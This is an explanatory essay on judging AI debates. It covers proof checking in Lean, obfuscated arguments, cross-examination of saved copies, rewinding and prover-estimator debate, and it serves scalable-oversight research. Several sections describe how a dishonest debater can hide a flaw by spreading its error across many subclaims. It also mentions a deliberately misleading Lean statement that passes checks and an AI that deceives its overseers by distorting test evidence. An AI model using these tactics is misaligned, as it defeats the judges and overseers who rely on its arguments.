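Igor Douven later supplied one. He argued that nobody can consistently *believe* a proposition like the one about Caesar, and that this explains why nobody can know it. The same idea helps with Moore's paradox, the separate puzzle of why it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Smid does not say whether Douven's solution succeeds, but he considers it the right kind of solution. He thinks it is better because it explains the restriction, and that the help with Moore's paradox is not essential. A judge should give that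 help more weight than Smid does, since a fluent model can invent an explanation for any restriction, but inventing one that also solves a problem its opponent chooses is harder.

The weakest part of Smid's account is its requirement that a demand for explanation be reasonable, because he admits he has no theory of when one is. Some philosophers call the standard axioms of set theory ad hoc because they avoid Russell's paradox without explaining it. George Boolos thought that most of them follow from the idea that sets form in stages, each from sets that already exist. Penelope Maddy argues that the axioms need no such explanation if they are simple, powerful and, as far as anyone knows, consistent. Maddy can point to decades of successful mathematics, but a model could generate the same defense of an assumption it has just made up, so the judge should ask what that assumption has achieved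 elsewhere.

### What proof checkers settle

Mathematicians can now have a computer check their proofs. Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, explains that someone who is unsure of a proof can translate it into such a language and see whether any step fails. Once both sides have agreed on the statement and the axioms, neither can slip in another assumption or reinterpret a step. Lean would have rejected the teacher's claim that some order of removal works until someone proved it.

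The remaining disputes are mainly about whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers, written by an AI model, that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the paper's code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result.

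Trying to prove a formal statement exposes some of the mistakes in it. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a translation that omits "positive" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will pass the checker, and the author will soon find out why.

A mistake that makes the statement *easier* to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version that replaces exact equality with a subtraction. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered statement for 20 and every other even number from 6 up. The proof passed all six of his checks.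 This is monster-barring in code, because a changed definition makes the claim true even though no one has proved what readers think it means.

Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to the Xena blog, the meaning of the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof goes through. This is reasonable evidence, because leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But the proof could still go through if a definition were too broad.

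The simplest protection is to settle the statement before anyone offers a proof. Lean's Comparator tool checks a proof against a statement fixed in advance and allows only listed axioms. If the statement leaves a definition for the prover to fill in, Comparator's documentation requires another check, possibly by a person. People can also test definitions on familiar examples. The Lean community describes doing this for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a proof by Peter Scholze, because a subtle mistake could have made the theorem meaningless.

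A valid Lean proof of a faithful statement does not show that the English proof is correct, because an AI translating the argument may have changed it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids (*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, 2026). This matters to people who want to learn from the written proof, but a judge who only has to decide whether a theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof if its statement is faithful.

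DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object more broadly that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it and using it, and that large numbers of machine proofs bypass this process. They open with a quotation from Lakatos, whose classroom illustrates their point, since the pupils learn about polyhedra by attacking a faulty proof. But this is mainly a reason to worry about understanding. Readers missed the hollow cube for about sixty years, so their criticism is not a more reliable test of truth than a proof checker.

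### Questions that can only be argued about

Most arguments about concepts and values have no formal version to check. In an essay on using AI to automate AI safety research, Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In ordinary science, people rely on experiments and on formal methods such as mathematical proof. People can evaluate what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, only by thinking and arguing. He considers the human record of evaluating such work fairly weak, because disagreements in these fields are widespread and persistent.

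Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends partly on timing. Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people have to evaluate it before anyone can test it. One of his examples is the original proposal for AI debate, which researchers have since tested. So a judge should first check whether any part of a conceptual argument has consequences that someone could test now.

Suppose no observation can settle the dispute. A model claims that lying is always wrong, and its opponent brings up a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. The model could reply as Delta would, that deceiving a murderer is not really lying, or as Beta would, that lying is wrong except to murderers. It could also return to its original argument. If that argument was that a lie deprives people of a truth they are entitled to, it does not apply to the murderer, who is not entitled to know. The model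 would then narrow its claim to say that it is wrong to lie to people who are entitled to the truth.

In new cases, this version implies that a doctor may not lie to a patient about a diagnosis to spare their feelings, but it gives no reason against lying to a nosy stranger about one's salary. The opponent can look for cases that the model did not address, much as the class looked for odd polyhedra. But people may disagree about whether lying to the stranger is wrong, whereas anyone can count the edges of a picture frame. The test is most useful for cases on which the judge and both debaters already agree. Even then, a model that accepts an unpopular verdict may be right.

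Consistency is easier to check. If a model excuses a lie by one political party and condemns the same lie by another, it has made at least one mistake, unless it can point to a relevant difference. As in Duhem's problem, the conflict does not show where the mistake is. Being consistent also proves little, because someone who defines polyhedra by Euler's formula is consistent.

The judge can also ask for the model's verdicts on a list of cases before the model learns the objection, then hold it to them in cross-examination. This makes it harder to tailor the principle to the objection. But a verdict given in advance can still be wrong, and a strict rule against changing it would punish honest corrections. The teacher, for example, was right to revise step 3 twice. A judge should be more lenient when a model announces a change and explains what was wrong with its earlier answer.

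Carlsmith recommends evaluating the process that produces an answer as well as the answer itself, partly by studying how an AI behaves on questions that people can check. For instance, a judge could assign a model the false side of a settled mathematical question and see whether it starts redefining terms. If it does, its redefinitions in a debate about ethics deserve more suspicion. Finding no redefinitions is less informative because, as Carlsmith warns, an AI deliberately deceiving its overseers could distort the evidence from such tests.

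## Obfuscated arguments and why they may show no repairs

In each example so far, the arguer has had a definite objection to answer, such as the hollow cube for Delta or the survey for the model defending the bus lanes. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a person defending a false answer can often avoid facing such an objection by giving an argument that the opponent knows is wrong but cannot fault at any particular step.

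### Debates about physics problems

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the first half-year of this work. They were looking for rules that would let people who know little about a subject get correct answers from experts, in the hope that similar rules would work for training AI systems. People who understood physics well played the part of powerful models. One honestly defended the correct answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

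The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because they thought honesty should have a clear advantage, not just a statistical edge. Their early free-text debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or changed what they meant by "the iceberg", sometimes including the air bubble and sometimes not. The team limited these tactics with measures such as having the debaters argue over one short claim at a time and letting them cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent.

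In one practice debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Beth Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe had the higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this second argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

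In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often create an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of claims in which every claim is supposed to follow from the ones below it. Near the top, nobody can tell which branch contains the mistake, and finding it seems to require going through every claim. Barnes and Christiano did not have a solution to this problem.

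This evidence is suggestive but limited. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had constructed a number of these arguments and judged that someone could get good at producing them with practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) are more confident. They write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the team's work and is probably where some debates will tend to end up. The debate about the pipes does suggest that such arguments can come up without much planning, but a few physics problems cannot show how often trained models would use them.

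### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show quickly that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

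1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater is supposed to know that one of these claims is false without knowing which. The example doesn't quite work as stated, because RSA-2048 has one prime factor below its square root and one above. If X is below the square root, the second claim must be false, and if X is above it, the first must be. The dishonest debater can avoid this by discussing only factors up to the square root, which is enough because every non-prime number has a factor in that range. Then exactly one claim is false, and the honest debater cannot say which, because anyone who could always tell which half of a range contained the factor could find it by halving the range about a thousand times.

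In the prime-counting game that Irving and colleagues used to explain debate, the opponent always names the half of the range with the false count. Their proof about optimal play assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always identify that half, but real debaters cannot always do so.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say that the proof about the primality test must contain a mistake that is too hard to find. The judge then has two arguments, each with an opponent who says it is flawed but cannot show where. If the judge checks individual steps, all of the honest debater's will be correct, but so will almost all of the dishonest debater's.

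Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake would then count in favor of the proof, but failing to find a factor would not count in favor of the dishonest argument. They expect realistic cases to be harder because the two arguments will look more alike, and they note that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

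### How a flaw becomes hard to find

Obfuscated arguments can be constructed the same way on any subject. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the subclaim is true, the debater can defend it honestly. If it is false, the debater can still assume it when defending the implication, and a false assumption makes a false answer easier to support. The debater then defends both the subclaim and the implication in the same way.

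Barnes and Christiano give an exact version in formal logic. Let F be the false core claim and A any statement with an even chance of being true. The debater claims A and G, where G is "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, since in logic an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. To defend A, the debater picks another even-chance statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". To defend G, the debater does the same with a third even-chance statement, C. Only one of the four new claims is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows.

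| A | Other statement | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | If C, then G |
| True | C is false | If (if C, then G), then G |
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |

Each further round doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an opponent who guessed which claim to challenge in each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes the opponent of an obfuscated argument as unable to do better than guess at random.

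In ordinary arguments the subclaims will not be related so neatly. Suppose an argument has ten independent subclaims, each with an even chance of being true. The probability that none is false is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so an opponent who knows the answer is wrong can be almost certain the argument is flawed. But about five of the ten subclaims will be false, and a judge who could check them directly would soon find one. The dishonest debater can avoid being caught only if the subclaims are too difficult to check directly and need their own arguments, in which the errors can be spread more thinly.

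An argument broken into steps simple enough to check may have 1,000 steps and only one flaw. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the flaw 2% of the time, and would have to check 900 to find it 90% of the time. Finding nothing wrong in 20 steps is very weak evidence that the argument is sound, because a sound argument would always pass this check and one with a single flaw would pass 98% of the time. The odds that the argument is sound rise by a factor of only 1/0.98, so a judge who started at 50% should move to about 50.5%.

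Barnes and colleagues describe how a debater could spread an error on purpose. Suppose both debaters can count certain numbers exactly in short intervals but usually have to estimate in long ones. They know the exact count for one long interval, and the dishonest debater overstates it by eight. The dishonest debater then splits the excess between the two halves of the interval, so that each count is too high by about four. If that excess is smaller than the error in the opponent's estimates, the opponent cannot tell which half to challenge. After ten rounds of halving, there are 1,024 short intervals and, if the estimates are fairly accurate, only about eight wrong counts. An opponent who picks a half at random each time has less than a 1% chance of reaching a wrong count.

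Random checks work much better if an argument can contain a few errors and still hold. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If a debater says that 66 of 99 papers meet this standard, and the claim is false, then at least 17 of those 66 must be incorrect or not support the claim. Ten random checks would find at least one of these about 96% of the time. But if the debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers meet the standard, a single bad paper could make the claim false, and ten checks would find that paper only 20% of the time.

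Li and colleagues also proved that no debate rules can avoid the checks that fragile arguments require if the rules treat human judgment as a black box, using its answers but no information about how people reach them. If every step has to be correct, the number of checks must grow in proportion to the number of steps.

An argument can also be obfuscated without anyone intending it. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare such an argument to a proposed software change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but even the programmer who wrote it is unlikely to know where they are.

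### Why there may be nothing to repair

An opponent who knows that a conclusion is false but cannot find the flaw in the argument faces Duhem's problem of deciding which assumption to blame. In an ad hoc rescue, the arguer blames whichever assumption is convenient. Someone making an obfuscated argument does not have to blame any assumption, because the rules leave it to the opponent to find the error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that under the classic rules a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the other's argument loses, so a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws as much as dishonest wins, since a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

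Suppose a model defends the bus lanes with a traffic simulation that depends on 1,000 estimates, one for each stretch of road. If the opponent shows that the estimate for Mill Street is wrong, the model has to change it or explain why it does not matter. The judge can then ask whether the new estimate has any independent support and whether there was a reason to expect it. But if nobody can find the bad estimate, the model never has to change anything, so the judge has no repair to test and no abandoned assumption that would lower the probability of the core claim. A fresh copy of the model that has not heard the objection may give the same argument, and cross-examination won't expose a contradiction if the model has been consistent all along.

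An opponent can still attack the conclusion directly, as with the survey, and the model may then have to make a repair. But when the attack is a long or unfamiliar argument, the model can reply that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The dishonest side in the debate about the pipes could have said this about the perpetual motion argument. The reply resembles Popper's fourth stratagem, the appeal to a derivation that nobody has produced, which he advised disregarding. However, an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument has to give the same reply. A judge who disregards it from both sides is left with two arguments that nobody has refuted.

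The judge could try to decide which argument is stronger overall. In the debate about the pipes, the perpetual motion argument might have won because it is simpler. But Barnes and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of comparison because they doubted it would work in subjects the judge does not understand.

Honest debaters sometimes have to repair their arguments even when their answer is correct. Barnes and Christiano drew up part of an honest argument for a correct answer about three icebergs and noticed that the debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on one of its claims. The debater would have to backtrack and restructure that part to cover all the forces on an iceberg, including gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

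An honest debater may therefore revise an argument while the dishonest debater changes nothing, and a judge who penalizes repairs will then favor the dishonest one. Asking whether each repair is principled would help, because accepted physics gives a good reason to include buoyancy in air. But this only removes a reason to distrust the honest debater, without giving the judge any reason to distrust the dishonest one.

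### Possible warning signs

Barnes and Christiano considered some features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones and concluded that honest arguments can have them too. A judge therefore cannot reliably use those features to decide which arguments to reject.

An obfuscated argument does not match the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but the same is often true of an honest expert's argument. Experts rely on shortcuts and intuitions, and to convince a layperson they have to justify these or lay out the whole argument without them. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many questions, but could write an argument that a layperson could verify, to the same standard and in a reasonable time, for far fewer of them.

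Obfuscated arguments are long, complicated and dependent on many conditions that must all hold, but so were the honest arguments in the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of the honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument complete. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' confidence differed very little, by at most about 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

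These examples show that a judge should not reject every long argument, but length and fragility could still be useful warning signs if honest debaters can usually avoid them. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that her method for constructing obfuscated arguments does not work for arbitrary claims. Irving replied that later experiments had lacked the power to detect the problem. It is therefore still uncertain how useful these warning signs are, although prover-estimator debate, a newer set of rules, already penalizes fragile arguments.

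Experts may notice that something is wrong even when they can't find the error. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might be suspicious of an argument about forces, because arguments about energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looks like. The expert also has to convince the judge, and may have no reason to offer except that they have solved many problems and this approach usually gets messy. The other debater can claim the opposite experience, and going through all the problems either of them has solved would take far too long. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step but is likely to meet the same difficulty.

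### What a judge can still check

An argument that never changes still has assumptions, and a judge can ask what supports each one, other than that the conclusion needs it. This will expose a careless debater who just asserts the subclaims. One reader of Barnes and Christiano proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's. The honest debater could point to any contradiction or unsupported statement.

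The reply was that this works only if the argument is short enough to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano note that such an argument doesn't need a debate, because a model trained to imitate human judgments could read every step and look for flaws. Lean similarly checks each step of a formal proof. Researchers originally hoped that debate could also handle arguments too long for anyone to write down.

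In those longer arguments, the debater can support every subclaim with further subclaims. If the judge asks about any one of them, the debater can offer some support for it, but the debate will end before anyone has checked them all. Looking for irrelevant padding will not help either, because the debater chose each subclaim for its relevance.

A more promising approach is to test whether the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. The judge could plant errors in copies of the argument and ask fresh copies of the opponent to find them. If they find nine out of ten and never report errors that aren't there, their failure to find one in the original multiplies the odds that it is sound by about ten. If they find none, that failure is no evidence that the original is sound. For the dishonest argument about RSA-2048, the judge could secretly multiply two other large primes and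 ask the models which part of the range contains the smaller one. They would do no better than chance, so the judge would know not to trust either side's claims about where the factors are.

The planted errors would have to be about as hard to find as the real one, and the judge cannot be sure that they are. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides long solutions to difficult problems, with the errors marked by experts, and on some of its tasks the experts did better than the best models of the time. Such collections can measure how well a model finds errors that an expert can find, but not how well it finds errors that everyone has missed.

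## Debate rules that fix commitments and penalize fragile arguments

The checks described so far mostly depend on a judge thinking of them and having time to carry them out. Researchers have tried to build such checks into the rules of debate. Cross-examination makes it risky for a debater to change its story, and prover-estimator debate removes the incentive to rely on a flawed argument, even if nobody can find the flaw.

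### Cross-examining a saved copy

OpenAI researchers introduced cross-examination to stop dishonest debaters from changing what their words meant. Under the rule Barnes and Christiano describe, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the answers to the judge. The copy was saved before the two sides went on to dispute a particular part of the argument, so it cannot pick the meaning most convenient for that dispute.

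Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. (There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7.) The debater offers two subclaims:

1. There are three primes between 0 and 5.
2. There are two primes between 5 and 10.

The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first subclaim, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Both lists are correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but then 5 is counted twice and the subclaims do not add up to five different primes. The debater can avoid being caught because the debate continues on only one part of the argument.

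With cross-examination, the opponent first asks a saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the opponent attacks the addition. If it says no, the opponent attacks the second subclaim, because 7 is then the only prime in the range. If several copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

An ordinary question could settle what "between" means. Cross-examination is more useful when a term has too many possible meanings to sort out in a short debate. For example, "commuting time" might or might not include waiting at stops, walking to them, or trips by car. The opponent can ask about all of these outside the main debate, and the judge needs to read only the answers that matter.

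The rule can also expose a repair that a debater invented later. If a model explains the survey by roadworks and claims it had always taken them into account, the opponent can ask a copy of the model from before the survey came up what was affecting traffic that month. The copy could not have fitted its answer to the survey, so the answer has the same advantage as a use-novel prediction. The opponent has a reason to ask, because a contradiction may win the debate.

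An honest debater may contradict itself when it corrects a mistake or answers an obscure question it had never considered. A contradiction therefore does not make the debater's conclusion false, and the judge should check whether the argument depends on the inconsistent answer.

Cross-examination cannot reveal an unknown flaw, because a saved copy of a debater has no more information than the original did. In the debate about RSA-2048, every copy of the dishonest debater can consistently deny that there is a factor in either range. Barnes and Christiano had hoped for more, because cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP when the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long even to check. But they concluded that if the debaters have realistic computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a far smaller class.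 These are roughly the conclusions that one debater could prove directly to the judge with a proof of manageable length.

### Rewinding a single model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the central idea of cross-examination for a single model with no opponent. In its setup, a verifier controls the computer the model runs on, so it can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The model's second answer cannot depend on the first question, because the restored model has no memory of it.

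They compare this to older proof systems in which a verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate, much as a detective interviews suspects in separate rooms, and show that rewinding one model is just as powerful. Those older systems can also settle exactly the questions in NEXP, so the theoretical gain from cross-examination probably has the same source.

Their main result concerns a long computation that repeatedly consults an outside source, such as human judgment. The model works out a complete list of the source's answers, and the verifier then saves the model's state. The verifier asks for a few randomly chosen entries, restoring the saved state before each question, and checks them against the source. It asks further questions, rewinding in the same way, to establish that the model combined the answers correctly.

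The method works only if the computation is robust, meaning that its output would stay the same if a small fraction of the source's answers were wrong. A model that reports a false output must therefore have more than that fraction of false entries in its list, so enough random checks will probably find one. Guan and colleagues proved that a model with a true output always passes, and one with a false output passes at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Repeating the procedure can make an undetected error arbitrarily unlikely. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) had already constructed proofs for robust computations without a second model, but rewinding greatly reduces the verifier's work.

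Guan and colleagues tested their method with an image classifier like the one in the first debate experiment, which guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. The largest computation took a majority vote over 67 million such guesses, and the verifier had to check only about 80 of them. This shows that the method reduces checking, but not that it is needed, because, as they point out, the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without the model's help by sampling guesses.

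The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does not restore. Cross-examination would fail in the same way, because a saved copy with access to the debater's later notes could identify the part in dispute.

Random checks would probably miss the flaw in an obfuscated argument, however, because such an argument is not robust and may contain only one.

### Prover-estimator debate

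Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for arguments of this kind. The two models have different jobs. The prover answers the question and defends its answer, and the estimator assigns probabilities to what the prover claims. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true. The estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
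3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the claim that the prover split. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference.
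5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the last round the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and the prover's payment depends on how far the estimator's figure was from this verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger if the estimator agrees with its answer. The stakes rise each round.

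Suppose the estimator gives the claim about the bus lanes a probability of 0.3. The prover says this is too low and splits the claim into subclaims about several independent sets of travel records. If the estimator's probabilities for these subclaims imply 0.8 for the main claim, the prover gains 0.5 times the stake for that round. If they imply 0.3, the prover gains nothing yet, but some of them must be too low if the lanes work. An honest prover can keep splitting the underestimated subclaims until the estimator contradicts itself or the judge corrects it. The rising stakes ensure that the prover's final gain outweighs its earlier losses, provided the argument is stable in a sense explained below.

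Suppose that the main claim is false, and that the prover supports it with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither model can tell which. Under the older rules, the opponent would have to pick one to challenge and would be wrong nine times out of ten. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and add that exactly one is false. Together, these estimates imply that the main claim is false, which is consistent with a low first estimate.

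The prover now has to say where the estimator is wrong. If it picks a subclaim at random and calls the estimate too low, the subclaim is true nine times out of ten, and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten the subclaim is false, and the prover loses 0.9. On average it gains nothing:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Calling the estimate too high doesn't help either. If the prover splits its chosen subclaim into ten more and again neither model can locate the flaw, the estimator can give each of these a 1% chance of being false. The estimator succeeds by spreading the probability of error across all the subclaims. This doesn't solve Duhem's problem, because neither model can yet identify which subclaim is false.

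The estimator needs to know roughly what the prover knows. If the prover knew which of the ten subclaims was false, it could always choose one of the others, call the estimate too low and gain 0.1. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving agreed that the method would not work if the prover were a much stronger model. He thinks a prover could not hide things from the estimator if the two models were similar and the estimator could see the prover's thoughts or context.

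### What the proofs guarantee

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of times the prover splits a claim before the judge decides, and let ρ (rho) measure how fragile the argument is. A low ρ means a sturdy argument.

*Completeness* is about honest provers. If the prover can answer the question and every subclaim correctly, and its argument is sturdy enough, then it can earn on average at least

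1/ρ^(d+1)

no matter how clever the estimator is. *Soundness* is about dishonest ones. For every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that answers correctly 60% of the time therefore earns at most about 60% of what an honest one can. Soundness holds even if the dishonest prover's arguments are fragile and obfuscated.

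If training finds the strategies that these results describe, the prover will learn to answer nearly all questions correctly. However, the soundness proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the truth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could do, since nobody has the truth to compare with. Training would have to find one some other way. The estimator must also assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, and the bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so a practical debate would have to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

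The guarantees also hold on average over many questions, so they are better suited to training a model than to settling a particular dispute. The final round relies on the judge's verdict, so a prover could exploit any consistent bias in the judge. Irving called this a big issue in the same discussion.

### Stability and its corrected definition

An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims can have only a limited effect on its conclusion. More exactly, suppose each correct answer to a subclaim is replaced by a wrong one with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance of this changing the conclusion is never more than ρ × ε, even if the errors occur in the most damaging combination.

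Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Suppose 8 of 12 studies are favorable, and the claim is that most studies support the drug. The majority disappears only if at least two of the favorable studies are wrong. If exactly two of them, chosen at random, are wrong, each favorable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the claim is certain to fail. The lowest possible ρ is therefore 1 ÷ 1/4, or 4. The same reasoning gives the other values in the table.

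| What the conclusion needs | ρ with 12 subclaims | ρ with 1,200 subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| A majority true, when two-thirds are | 4 | 4 |
| A majority true, when barely more than half are (7 or 601) | 7 | 601 |
| Every subclaim true | 12 | 1,200 |

Li and colleagues study the same quantity, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. In their example of 99 papers, ρ is about 3.9 when 66 papers support the claim, but it rises to 50 when only 50 papers do. This is why random checks worked much better with 66 supporting papers.

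Stability matters because a dishonest estimator can also spread its error across many subclaims. Suppose a true claim depends on 12 true subclaims, and the estimator falsely gives the claim a probability of 0. It can justify this by saying that exactly one of the 12 is false and giving each a probability of 11/12. It is then wrong about each subclaim by only 1/12. If ρ is 4, the stakes rise fourfold each round, so the honest prover's potential gain shrinks to a third every time this happens. In the drug study example, the estimator would have to be wrong by at least 1/4 about some study, so the fourfold rise in stakes would keep the potential gain from shrinking.

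Setting ρ to 12 would protect the honest prover, but its guaranteed reward would be tiny. Training needs roughly ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and about 250,000 if ρ is 12. An argument that splits 12 ways five times also has about 250,000 endpoints, so the debate would save nothing over checking all of them.

The first version of the theorem, from 2025, contained an error because it defined stability using each subclaim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

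The two definitions give different results when errors are connected. Suppose ten traffic surveys all used the same counter, and the estimated chance that it was broken is 10%. Each survey's probability of being right falls only slightly, from 1 to 0.9. But if one survey is wrong, all the others are too, so the conditional probability that any of them is right falls to 0.

The correction also affects how much one can expect of a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving had explained stability in 2025 by saying that someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. Independent pieces of evidence can reinforce one another like this. But if the subclaims might all fail together, 90% confidence in each cannot guarantee more than 90% confidence in the conclusion, and in the drug example it guarantees only 60%.

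### True arguments that the rules reject

A prover with a correct answer can lose if it has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because the rules provide no way to tell a true argument from a false one when both are fragile. The prover needs only one stable argument, and it should learn during training to look for one. But some truths may have no stable argument that the prover can find. A mathematical proof usually fails if a single step is wrong, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

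Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's opinion much about how serious the obfuscation problem is. In her comments on the 2025 post, she wrote that the rules do not solve the examples she and Christiano originally gave. The difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, questioned this and suggested that most people who knew about the problem should find the new result significant.

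Prover-estimator debate can reward a stable argument that is too long for anyone to check in full, so it does more than ignore suspicious arguments. But Barnes is right that the fragile honest arguments from her physics debates would probably still lose. How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters can find sturdier arguments, which Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open question. Barnes thinks honest debaters clearly cannot do this in some cases, such as when a model has learned to translate a language without seeing example translations, though she allows that such cases may be rare.

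In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models with these rules. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, and a stronger model served as the judge. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed its behavior, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

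Guan and Hou conclude that rules which reward honesty in theory do not necessarily teach models to be honest. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence for this is weak because their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and they list model size among the likely causes. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, and they don't regard the results as refuting the theory.
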